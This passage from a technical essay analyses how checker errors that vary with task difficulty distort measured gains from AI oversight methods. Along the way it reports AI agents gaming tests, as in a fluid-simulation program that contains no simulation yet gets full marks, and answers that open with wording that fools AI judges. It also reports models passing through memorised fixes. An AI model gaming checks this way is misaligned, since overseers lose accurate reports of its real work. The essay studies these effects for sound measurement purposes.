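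Checker error can be differential even when the same checker marks both conditions, because a method can change how often the checker misclassifies the overseer's judgements. In the shared-mistakes example, the checker counted 8 of the unaided overseer's 20 wrong judgements as right (40%), and 36 of the aided overseer's 39 (92%).

Even in the hidden-gain example, the error is differential when the researcher pools the two bands. The method adds correct judgements on hard tasks, where the checker is least reliable, so the share of correct judgements counted as wrong rises from 17% to 20%, and the share of wrong judgements counted as right falls from 32% to 27%. The researcher has to do the calculation band by band because the error is non-differential within each band.

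*Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) also distinguishes independent from dependent errors, which gives four types in all. Errors are dependent when errors in measuring the exposure are related to errors in measuring the outcome. A researcher normally knows which judgements the overseer made with the method, so the exposure is measured without error. An aid that leads the overseer to repeat the checker's mistakes causes differential error, not dependent error.

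Differences in error between groups can matter more than the overall amount of error. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of medical screening, attributes most of the bias to false positives, particularly to the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates. For a benchmark checker, a false positive is a wrong judgement marked as correct. In simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a test that detected 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people made the vaccine look less effective than it was. Swapping the two percentages made it look more effective than it was.

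*How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples in which error that is only approximately non-differential biases an effect away from zero. The same can happen when measuring an overseer's accuracy. Suppose the checker is wrong on 20 of 100 episodes, and the overseer is wrong on 20 both with and without the method. If the overseer shares 4 of the checker's mistakes without the method and 6 with it, its measured accuracy, which is its agreement with the checker, rises from 68% to 72% while its true accuracy stays at 80%.

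Even when measurement error is exactly non-differential, a single study can overestimate an effect, because the bias towards zero describes the average over many repetitions of the study. Researchers therefore can't assume, as some do, that measurement error makes the true effect at least as large as the one they found. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) shows this with simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%, a risk ratio of 1.5. The simulated records classified exposure correctly for 80% of exposed people and 80% of unexposed people. The average estimate of the risk ratio was 1.28, but 19% of the studies overestimated the true value, and 9% gave a ratio below 1, as if the exposure were protective.

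Random variation can outweigh the bias from misclassification, whether the exposure is misclassified, as in the study by Jurek and colleagues, or the outcome is, as with a checker. A researcher who measures a gain of 4 points with an imperfect checker therefore cannot assume that the true gain is at least 4 points.

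## How checker error changes a measured gain in agent success

In the pass-rate design, the measured gain from oversight is the rise in the agent's pass rate. The oversight may come from a critic that finds mistakes for the agent to repair, a judge that chooses among several attempts, or training that rewards the attempts an overseer approved.

### When the error rates stay fixed

Let q_d be the share of attempts in difficulty band d that are correct, which the judging formulas called s_d. A pass is either a correct attempt that escapes a false fail or a wrong attempt that gets a false pass, so the band's pass rate is

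q_d(1 − β_d) + (1 − q_d)α_d

If the method raises q_d by Δq_d, correct attempts replace wrong ones. Each new correct attempt passes with probability 1 − β_d, but the wrong attempt it replaces would have passed with probability α_d. As long as the method leaves both error rates alone,

true gain = Σ w_d Δq_d

measured gain = Σ w_d (1 − α_d − β_d) Δq_d

In an invented benchmark, half the episodes are easy and half are hard. The method has no effect on the easy ones. On the hard ones, the checker passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails 50% of correct ones, and the method raises true success from 20% to 40%. For every 100 hard attempts:

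| | Correct | Correct and passed | Wrong | Wrong and passed | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 18 |
| With the method | 40 | 20 | 60 | 6 | 26 |

The measured pass rate on hard tasks rises by 8 points instead of the true 20. Across both bands, the true gain is 10 points and the measured gain is 4. With 500 episodes in each condition, the standard error of either gain is about 3 points, so the researcher would probably detect a 10-point gain but could easily mistake a 4-point gain for chance.

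Checker error can also make a true gain look like a loss. Suppose the checker fails 5% of correct attempts on easy tasks and never passes a wrong one. Each percentage point of true change in success on easy tasks then adds 0.95 points to the measured change, while each point on hard tasks adds only 0.40. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, a method that loses 10 points on easy tasks and gains 20 on hard ones has a true overall gain of 5 points but a measured change of −0.75 points.

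The earlier rough estimate of β for SWE-bench Verified tasks longer than an hour was 41%, compared with 50% in this example. With α still at 10%, the 10-point gain would show up as 4.9 points.

Stronger tests lower the false-pass rate α but may raise the false-fail rate β, and the measured gain depends on their sum. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that added tests cut the average false-pass rate on 300 programming problems from 8.27% to 2.11%, without raising it on any of them. But fewer known-correct solutions passed on 134 of the 257 problems that received generated tests. If the false-fail rate had risen by more than 6.2 points on average, the stricter checker would have shrunk a measured gain more than the lenient one did.

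The same relation holds when the checker's verdict is the reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected reward is α for a wrong answer and 1 − β for a correct one, a difference of 1 − α − β. The paper assumes that both rates are the same for every answer but acknowledges that in real training they can depend on the answer's content.

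### When the method changes the error rates

An oversight method can alter which kinds of correct and wrong work the agent submits, and some kinds pass more easily than others. Write q′_d for the success rate with the method, and Δα_d and Δβ_d for the changes in the error rates. The measured gain is then

Σ w_d [(1 − α_d − β_d)Δq_d + (1 − q′_d)Δα_d − q′_dΔβ_d]

The second and third terms can produce a measured gain when Δq_d is zero. The table compares three methods on the same invented benchmark, with gains in percentage points over both bands.

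| Effect of the method on hard tasks | True success | α | β | Pass rate | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 18% | | |
| The agent solves more tasks | 40% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 26% | 10 | 4 |
| Selection favours wrong solutions that the tests accept | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30% | 0 | 6 |
| The agent learns details that only the tests require | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 26% | 0 | 4 |

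Selection adds no correct solutions, but its measured gain of 6 points makes it look better than the method that helps the agent solve more tasks. This could happen if the agent wrote several patches and a judge preferred those that passed a few obvious checks similar to the developers' tests. When every patch was wrong, the judge would tend to pick one that the benchmark would also accept.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which a wrong attempt would need very little help to pass. The agent has to write a program that simulates fluid flow. One 134-line program contains no simulation. It evaluates formulas printed in the task description and reports its own error as zero, yet it gets full marks once one of its outputs has the right name. A reviewer who only reminded the agent to check its output names would raise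 the pass rate without making the program any better.

Checkers that use a language model can respond to wording alone. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which such checkers accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. Training an agent against a checker like this could teach it to begin its answers that way.

The last method in the table changes β. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, adding the missing requirement to flawed tasks raised a small model's pass rate by about 26 percentage points. A critic that supplied the same information would be credited with improving the agent's programming, even if the agent's earlier patches had already resolved the issues.

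α may also rise because the agent is getting better. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, using an extended set of tests called HumanEval+ to decide which solutions were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The ranking of the models by accuracy almost matched their ranking by false-pass rate (a correlation of 0.97). The five models in *SWE-ABS* showed the same pattern on repository tasks.

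If a critic has a similar effect, removing obvious mistakes and leaving subtle ones, the measured gain can exceed the true gain. For example, if a checker never fails correct work, and true success rises from 40% to 60% while α, the share of failed attempts the checker passes, rises from 5% to 20%, then the pass rate rises from 43% to 68%. A true gain of 20 points is measured as 25. The effect was observed between models, though, not between one agent's work with and without a critic. To correct for α, a researcher needs to measure it in both conditions.

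A change in α can also hide a gain. In the baseline, 8 of 100 hard attempts are wrong but pass. If a careful critic corrects those 8 and they still pass, true success rises from 20% to 28% while the pass rate stays at 18%. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the task is to maximise a total score by removing neighbouring pairs of elements. One candidate program passed all of the benchmark's tests but gave the wrong answer on an input constructed by an AI verifier. A selector that chose a correct program instead would raise true success but not the benchmark's pass rate.

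### Choosing among repeated attempts

The clearest case of selection raising α is an agent that keeps trying until its work passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false passes cap the gain from this kind of resampling, which many researchers at the time hoped would let weak models match strong ones. However many attempts the agent makes, it stops at the first one that passes, and some passing solutions are wrong.

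They selected solutions with HumanEval's original tests and judged them with HumanEval+. Many of the weaker models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because a larger share of their passing solutions were wrong. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that stronger models have a higher α. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an α of 1.5%, about 12% of its passes are wrong, compared with about 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time and has an α of 31%.

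Difficulty matters here even if α is the same on every task. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval+ by dividing the tasks into easy ones (58%), which it solves 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), which it solves 13% of the time. They set α at 25% and β at zero. On the first attempt, 16% of the solutions that pass are wrong. This share rises to 42% on the second attempt, because the tasks that need one are mostly hard, and to 58% on the third.

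Now suppose a researcher scores this agent with the same tests that it uses to select. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Tasks | Correct, one attempt | Passed, one attempt | Correct, unlimited attempts | Passed, unlimited attempts | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87% | 90% | 96% | 100% | 9 | 10 |
| Hard | 13% | 35% | 37% | 100% | 24 | 65 |
| All | 56% | 67% | 72% | 100% | 16 | 33 |

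The measured gain is about right on easy tasks and nearly three times too large on hard ones. A researcher who saw only the pass rates would conclude that resampling had solved the hard tasks completely. Stroebl and colleagues likewise note that they would not have seen the gap in their own experiment if they had used HumanEval both to select and to score.

On SWE-bench the agent does not see the tests, so a selector must use something else, such as a judge or model-written tests. The measured gain will be inflated only to the extent that the selector favors wrong solutions that the hidden tests also pass. The 2024 results also come from short functions, and HumanEval+ is an imperfect reference. It failed one solution for raising an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the problems are often ambiguous about such cases.

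They also argued that false fails do less harm to resampling, because the agent can try again until a correct solution passes. This argument doesn't hold if the tests reject every correct solution, and in 2024 they were unsure whether that happens in practice. The later audits of SWE-bench suggest that it does, or nearly does. None of the 30 leading submissions passed pylint-4661, where the test requires the cache directory. All 30 patches passed the loosened test that Aggarwal and Hu used, although that test was lenient.

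On a task like this, an agent that keeps trying can stop only at a wrong solution, if it stops at all. In the invented hard band, the checker fails 50% of correct attempts (β) and passes 10% of wrong ones (α). If every correct attempt has the same 50% chance of being failed, unlimited resampling raises true success from 20% to 56%. If instead the checker rejects every correct attempt on half of the tasks and none on the other half, true success rises only to 36%. It reaches 71% on the sound tasks but falls from 20% to zero on the flawed ones. The pass rate is 100% in both cases.

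Iyengar's follow-up, published in October 2026, gives a formula for a limited number of attempts. On a task where a share p of attempts pass and a share a both pass and are correct, the probability of submitting a correct solution after N attempts is

(a / p)[1 − (1 − p)^N]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one attempt passes, and a / p is the share of passes that are correct. More attempts raise the probability towards 1 but do not change a / p.

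Other kinds of selector have similar limits. When Llama 3 8B produced up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, at least one answer was correct on 98% of them, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%. Adding more judges does not always help. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the success rate by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority vote added 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many answers the judges had to choose from.

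The GPQA results also show why it matters to analyze difficulty bands separately. With 64 answers per question, Iyengar used the judges' average error rates to predict a gain of 10.0 points from the extra judge calls, but the actual gain was 4.8. A prediction that matched each question's answers with the error rates for that question gave 4.6. The first prediction was too high because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. These judges select answers, whereas a checker scores them, but a researcher who corrects a gain with one average α and β for a whole benchmark would run the same risk.

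Iyengar also used SWE-bench Verified, where one agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 tasks and an AI verifier rated each patch. When the agent made a single attempt and submitted it only if the verifier rated it at least 50% likely to be correct, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar attributes the fall to the verifier rejecting correct patches when the agent had no second attempt. However, "correct" here means that the patch passed SWE-bench's tests. Some of the rejected patches may have passed those tests despite being wrong, and the verifier was right to reject those.

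### Gains on tasks that should be almost impossible

If the tests for a task reject nearly every correct patch, solving the task more often should barely affect the pass rate. If they reject 95% of correct patches (β) and accept 2% of incorrect ones (α), an agent that went from never solving the task to always solving it would raise its pass rate by 3 points. So if the pass rate on such tasks jumps by 30 points, better solutions to the stated problem cannot explain the whole increase. Either the error rates changed or the auditors misjudged the tests.

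In February 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name, a note that Django might have added it around version 4.1 or 4.2, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model's training data had included information about Django's release notes.

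Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, as much as many oversight methods could be expected to add. Some of the 31 passes may represent real progress, because a patch must work as well as use the right parameter name. But an earlier model might have solved the same issue and failed only because it used a different name. OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks and does not say how many of them earlier models had passed, so readers can't tell from its report how much of the 6.2 points came from memory.

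OpenAI searched more widely for memorised fixes by using GPT-5 to prompt three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's exact wording. Given a task number and part of one sentence from a Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote out the developers' fix, including the exact condition they had added.

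In an oversight experiment, the same agent usually works with and without the critic, so any fixes it has memorized raise both pass rates and partly cancel out of the gain. They do not cancel if the critic is a different model that has memorized fixes the agent cannot recall. The critic might then tell the agent to add an `edit_only` parameter, and its recall would be mistaken for excellent reviewing. The same mistake would occur if discussion with the critic merely prompted the agent to recall the fix.

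For these reasons, a gain concentrated on flawed tasks is a warning sign. It doesn't prove that the method exploited the tests, partly because agents have more room to improve on flawed tasks. The 30 leading submissions that Aggarwal and Hu studied passed only 31% of the tasks that the judges had flagged and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks make up 23% of SWE-bench Verified but account for 2,434 of the submissions' 3,838 failures, or 63%. A method that turned failures into passes at random would make 63% of its gain on flagged tasks, so researchers should compare the observed share with 63%, not 23%.

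The agent may also have worked out the missing detail from the repository. A method that makes it read the surrounding code more carefully, or compare its patch with similar functions, could lead it to the developers' choice without any knowledge of the tests. This differs from remembering the answer, and maintainers would value it, but by the definition used here it is still not a true gain if the earlier patch already met the task as stated.

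To distinguish inference from memory, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models to produce the required detail from the issue alone, then again with access to the repository, and comparing models released at different times. A model that has to read Django's code before it can name `edit_only` probably inferred the name. Memory is more likely if the model can name it from the issue alone and models trained before Django 4.1 cannot.

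## Why gap-recovered scores, abstention and cleaned task sets can mislead

Researchers often adjust an oversight result before publishing it. They may divide the gain by the gap to expert performance, let the overseer skip tasks it is unsure about, or remove tasks with known flaws. Each adjustment changes how much the hard tasks count, so it can make the result misleading when checker error varies with difficulty.

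### Dividing the gain by the gap to experts

A gain of 10 points is more impressive if experts are 15 points ahead of the unaided overseer than if they are 50 points ahead. *Performance gap recovered* expresses the gain as a share of that distance:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − unaided accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − unaided accuracy)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the gap-recovered score to Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Their ceiling was the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels, while in a sandwiching experiment the ceiling is the experts' accuracy. In the MMLU trial by Bowman and colleagues, assistance recovered 18 of the 33 points between unaided participants and experts, or 55%.

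Suppose the checker has the same error rate e on all tasks, below one half, and its mistakes are unrelated to the overseer's. By the earlier formula, a true accuracy of a is measured as e + (1 − 2e)a. The numerator and denominator of the gap-recovered score are both multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the factor cancels. For example, if e is 10%, true accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% are measured as 58%, 70% and 82%. The plain gain shrinks from 15 points to 12, but the gap recovered is still 50%.

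The factor cancels only if the same checker scores all three accuracies. If the researcher took the 90% ceiling from the experts' own grading, the result would be 12/32, or 38%. A similar problem arises if the model that sets the ceiling was trained on a flawed checker's verdicts. It may learn to repeat the checker's errors, which would raise the measured ceiling and make every method look worse.

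When the error rate varies between bands, the factor no longer cancels. Let G_d be the true gap between the unaided overseer and the ceiling in band d, and R_d the share of it that the method recovers. Then

true gap recovered = Σ w_d G_d R_d / Σ w_d G_d

measured gap recovered = Σ w_d (1 − 2e_d) G_d R_d / Σ w_d (1 − 2e_d) G_d

The true and measured gap-recovered scores are both weighted averages of R_d, the share of the gap that the method recovers in difficulty band d. The measured score gives less weight to bands where the checker errs more, but it is still correct if R_d is the same in every band.

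The next example uses the earlier invented benchmark, which has equal numbers of easy and hard episodes and checker error rates of 2% on the easy ones and 40% on the hard ones. One aid adds 20 points on hard tasks, and the other adds 10 points on easy tasks.

| | Unaided | Hard-task aid | Easy-task aid | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, easy | 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| True accuracy, hard | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
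| True accuracy, overall | 65% | 75% | 70% | 94% |
| Measured accuracy, overall | 64.4% | 66.4% | 69.2% | 77.0% |
| True gap recovered | | 34% | 17% | |
| Measured gap recovered | | 16% | 38% | |

The hard-task aid recovers twice as much of the true gap as the easy-task aid, but less than half as much of the gap measured by the checker. Hard tasks account for 69% of the true gap but only 32% of the measured gap.

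With the rough error rates for SWE-bench Verified, 4% on tasks under 15 minutes and 27% on tasks over an hour, both aids would appear to recover 26% of the gap, even though one was twice as good as the other.

Calculating the gap recovered separately for each band removes this distortion but makes the result on hard tasks very noisy. In the example, the true gap on hard tasks is 40 points, but the measured gap is only 8. With 250 hard episodes in each condition, the measured gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the researcher would be dividing by a number barely distinguishable from zero.

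### Letting the overseer abstain

An overseer that can *abstain* declines to judge some episodes, and the researcher reports its accuracy on the rest. This is reasonable if the overseer abstains where it is likely to be wrong. But its measured accuracy also rises if it abstains where the checker is likely to be wrong.

Suppose the overseer is right on 80% of episodes in both bands of the invented benchmark. Its measured accuracy is 78.8% on easy tasks and 56% on hard ones, or 67.4% overall. If it sets all the hard tasks aside, its measured accuracy rises by 11.4 points to 78.8%, even though it judges hard tasks as well as easy ones.

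Abstaining on hard tasks can lower an overseer's true accuracy while raising its measured accuracy. For example, an overseer with an aid designed for hard tasks might be right on 90% of them and 75% of easy ones. If it abstained on the hard tasks, its true accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 75%, but its measured accuracy would rise from 66% to 74%. The distortion is modest in the more common case, where the overseer is right on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. Abstaining then raises true accuracy by 15 points and measured accuracy by 18.

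The overseer can also *escalate* hard tasks to an expert instead of dropping them. If the original overseer is right on 80% of tasks in both bands and the expert is right on 95% of the hard ones, escalation raises true accuracy from 80% to 87.5%, but measured accuracy rises only from 67.4% to 68.9%. By measured accuracy, dropping the hard tasks would seem far more useful than having an expert judge them.

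Tuning the abstention threshold on checker verdicts makes this more likely, because the threshold that gives the highest agreement with the checker will exclude episodes on which the overseer and the checker tend to disagree, including those where the overseer was right.

Other methods instead seek out uncertain cases. In machine learning, *uncertainty sampling* means requesting labels for the examples that the model being trained classifies with the least confidence. Those examples can improve the model most, but labellers may also get them wrong more often. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated this trade-off on three public datasets of breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. Each run began with 20 trusted labels and added 100 more in batches of five, chosen either by uncertainty or at random. Uy retrained a simple classifier after every batch and tested it on labels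 with no added errors.

Uy added errors to the training labels in two ways. In one, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose with the difficulty d of the example, which a separate model rated from 0 to 1:

q = ρ + γ(d − d̄)

Here q is the chance the label is wrong, ρ is the average error rate, d̄ is the average difficulty, and γ is set so q stays between 0 and 45%. If ρ is 10% and d̄ is 0.3, labels are wrong 1% of the time on the clearest examples and 31% of the time on the most ambiguous.

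With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the whole run. On the tumour data, difficulty-linked errors reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did, at six of the eight error rates tested. The other two datasets showed no statistically supported difference. On all three, uncertainty sampling still beat random sampling on average, even when 30% of labels were wrong.

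Uy also tested whether wrong labels do more damage when they fall on difficult examples. The comparison used evenly spread errors that were frequent enough for uncertainty sampling to collect about as many wrong labels as it did when errors were linked to difficulty. Uy found no statistically supported evidence that difficulty-linked errors did extra damage, and in two comparisons on the telescope data the classifier did better with them.

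These results are consistent with uncertainty sampling doing worse because it collects more wrong labels, but Uy does not report how many each strategy collected. The formula implies that uncertainty sampling would collect more wrong labels whenever the classifier and the model rating difficulty do poorly on the same examples, though real labellers may behave differently.

In an oversight experiment, the checker's errors affect the score itself, whereas the errors Uy describes affect only what the classifier learns. An expert reviewer who is right 95% of the time will score 59% on the invented benchmark if a researcher evaluates them only on the hard tasks that an overseer escalated.

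### When wrong labels change a ranking

Removing or correcting wrong labels does not always change which model scores highest. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets. Crowd workers then checked the flagged labels, or a sample of them where there were too many to check. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

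Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the full test set. But on the corrected images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

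The way the errors were found may explain part of the reversal. The software used ResNet-50's predictions to flag ImageNet labels, and an image entered this subset only if people agreed on a different label. This favours ResNet-50, and probably related models such as ResNet-18, over models that had agreed with the original labels. Still, the result shows that a stable overall ranking can hide a reversal on a small group of items. In an oversight experiment, that group could be the hard tasks.

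*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found smaller changes on a benchmark with many more errors. It examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify. Among the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label. When Guo accepted as correct answers only objects that human annotators had found in the image, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Many wrong labels therefore may not change a ranking much if they affect the models about equally.

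### What filtering removes

Removing a flawed task is cheaper than correcting it, but the hard tasks go first. Dropping every task in SWE-bench Verified that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as overspecified would have this effect:

| Estimated time | Tasks before | Share | Tasks after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 39% | 168 | 44% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52% | 196 | 51% |
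| Over 1 hour | 45 | 9% | 19 | 5% |
| All | 500 | 100% | 383 | 100% |

OpenAI's 2024 screening had already removed most of the long tasks, and the 19 that would now remain are too few to detect even a large gain. If a method raised an overseer's accuracy on long tasks from 60% to 80%, the standard error of that 20-point gain would be about 14 points with 19 tasks and 9 points with 45, assuming one separate episode per task in each condition. More attempts at each task would help only somewhat, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

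Filtering also shrinks the gain in the overall average. If the method helps only on long tasks, its 20-point gain on them raises the average by 1.8 points across the original 500 tasks, but by only 1.0 across the filtered set, even with perfect labels. Keeping every task and accepting a 27% error rate on the long ones would give a measured gain of about 0.8 points, so for the average, filtering does little better than leaving the errors in.

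The researcher could give the 19 remaining tasks extra weight to make up for the 26 that were lost. This assumes that oversight works equally well on both groups. The lost tasks had tests that depended on choices the issue left open, and an overseer may find it harder to judge work that involves such choices. If a method helps with those judgements, the reweighted score would not show the improvement.

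The case for filtering is still strong, because many tasks that look hard are faulty. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. A test set that kept such images for their difficulty would mostly measure whether models reproduce labelling mistakes.

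How strictly to filter tasks also depends on the benchmark's purpose. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable than it was, so a strict filter made sense. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of image-understanding questions, also filters strictly, because it has more questions than it needs. It discards anything ambiguous, mislabelled or unreadable, even though some valid hard questions will be lost too. This removed 42% of the spatial reasoning questions but under 1% in some other categories.

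That loss would harm most oversight experiments, especially if the filter uses difficulty itself as evidence of error. One filter in *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, drops the hardest 5% of items because they are the most likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, but those items are also the most useful for distinguishing between strong judges.

Automatic cleaning can also unintentionally remove hard examples that are sound. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026), a program searched training data for corrupted examples and sometimes removed sound ones. When 10% of the data was corrupted, 74% of the sound examples it removed were among the hardest fifth. When 40% was corrupted, almost none of them were. The 74% partly reflects how the study defines difficulty, because its difficulty score is related to the score the program uses. The share also depends on the cut-off for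 "hard". At 5% corruption, 18% of the sound examples removed were in the hardest tenth, and 81% were in the hardest 30%.

Checking the labels of difficult items avoids mistaking difficulty for error. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. Two earlier teams of annotators had relabelled all of them, and both teams agreed that 444 showed only the object named in their label. These verified images were easier than the full set but still hard. A separate group of 36 models classified 44% of them correctly, compared with 22% of all 5,735.

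Such checking probably needs people. Guo also tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which together had caught 89% of overspecified tests in the coding audit. On ImageNet images chosen because classifiers had failed on them, the pair caught 68% of wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, another difficult set, they caught only 7% of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. Researchers therefore cannot assume that AI judges validated on one set of tasks will clean another equally well.

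### Repairing tasks instead

Changing a flawed task's tests or description can often fix it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, repaired 391 this way and discarded the other 89, leaving 642 tasks. Removing every defective task would have left 251.

When a test checked behaviour that the description did not mention, Dan and colleagues added the behaviour to the description. In one task, an agent must list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name can't be read, the hidden test expects "Sample", taken from the folder "Sample.app", but the description did not tell agents to drop the ".app" ending. After Dan and colleagues added this instruction, five systems solved the task, which every earlier system had failed. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developers had written their code, because stating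 the requirement would have given away the solution.

To check each repair, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the developers' fix wrote a solution from the new description. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests. That is better evidence than the developers' own fix passing, but it shows only that one more solution can pass. The work was also labor-intensive, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours.

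A separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from problems that others had reported. According to Aggarwal and Hu, 119 problem tasks were collected and 102 revised, of which 75 had overly narrow tests. Dan and colleagues write that its changes were validated with trial runs by AI models, whereas they themselves used engineers and never altered a test to match a description. Trial runs are cheaper, but a model may pass because it has memorized the original fix, even if the new description is still incomplete.

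Whether to change the tests or the description depends partly on the experiment. Loosening the tests doesn't change the task, so a researcher can apply the new tests to episodes that agents have already completed. However, looser tests may also accept incorrect work, as the loosened pylint test would for `/tmp/pylint`. A fuller description keeps the tests equally strict and removes an ambiguity that the overseer would otherwise have to judge, but agents have to attempt the task again because they wrote their old patches for a different description.

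Repairing a task set can leave an oversight experiment with very little wrong work to catch. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so an overseer that approved all of the model's submissions would be 99.4% accurate by the checker's verdicts. A weaker agent such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which failed about 82 of the tasks, would supply more mistakes.

Dan and colleagues also offer a set of 51 hard tasks on which scores range from 53% to 98%. They started with tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, then had experts review them. They edited 39 of the 51 descriptions after selecting the tasks, so some tasks may have qualified because of defects they have since fixed.

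*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the upkeep of Terminal-Bench, recommends recording any change in difficulty that a repair causes rather than adjusting the task to restore its old pass rate. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) instead removed tasks that stayed broken or became too easy after repair, leaving 82. This keeps a benchmark challenging, but any flaw that the reviewers missed makes a task look harder and therefore more likely to be kept. An oversight researcher would do better to keep the newly easy tasks and move them to an easier difficulty band.

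## How to measure checker error by difficulty and correct the gain

A researcher with one experiment to score can have experts review some of the episodes and use their findings to correct the measured gain, without repairing the whole benchmark.

### Drawing the sample

The researcher should fix the difficulty bands before anyone looks at the checker's verdicts, because someone who sets them afterwards can move the line between easy and hard until the result looks good. Estimates of working time, like those OpenAI collected for SWE-bench, are suitable. Asking a language model how hard each item is seems to work less well. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the models' errors rose with the difficulty they reported in six of seven cases, but the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.31, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy.

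Experts then review separate random samples of passes and fails in every band. Dong and colleagues reviewed only fails, so their audit cannot give a false-pass rate. In the pass-rate design, each condition needs its own samples, because the oversight method may change the error rates. The experts should not know which condition an episode came from or how the checker marked it.

Passes and fails usually differ in number, so the researcher has to weight the results. Suppose a hard band contains 400 episodes, of which the checker passed 100 and failed 300, and experts review 50 of each:

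| Checker's verdict | Reviewed | Found correct | Found wrong | Episodes each one stands for | Correct in the band | Wrong in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Fail | 50 | 5 | 45 | 6 | 30 | 270 |

The false-fail rate β is 30/110, or 27%, and the false-pass rate α is 20/290, or 7%. Without the weights, the same reviews would give 11% and 18%, wrongly making the false-pass rate look like the higher of the two. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses an AI model to find pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, weights its reviewed reports in this way. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) chose its human-reviewed sample partly by an AI judge's predictions and did not weight it. The paper warns that the resulting error rates are not population estimates.

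The experts also need to see what the agent did, not only what it claimed. *RealClawBench* (2026) compared two AI auditors with human labels on agent tasks. The auditor that saw only the final output missed 64.9% of the completed tasks and credited 21.0% of the uncompleted ones. For the auditor given tool summaries and other evidence from the run, those rates were 12.3% and 4.2%. A human reviewer who saw only the final message would presumably make some of the same mistakes.

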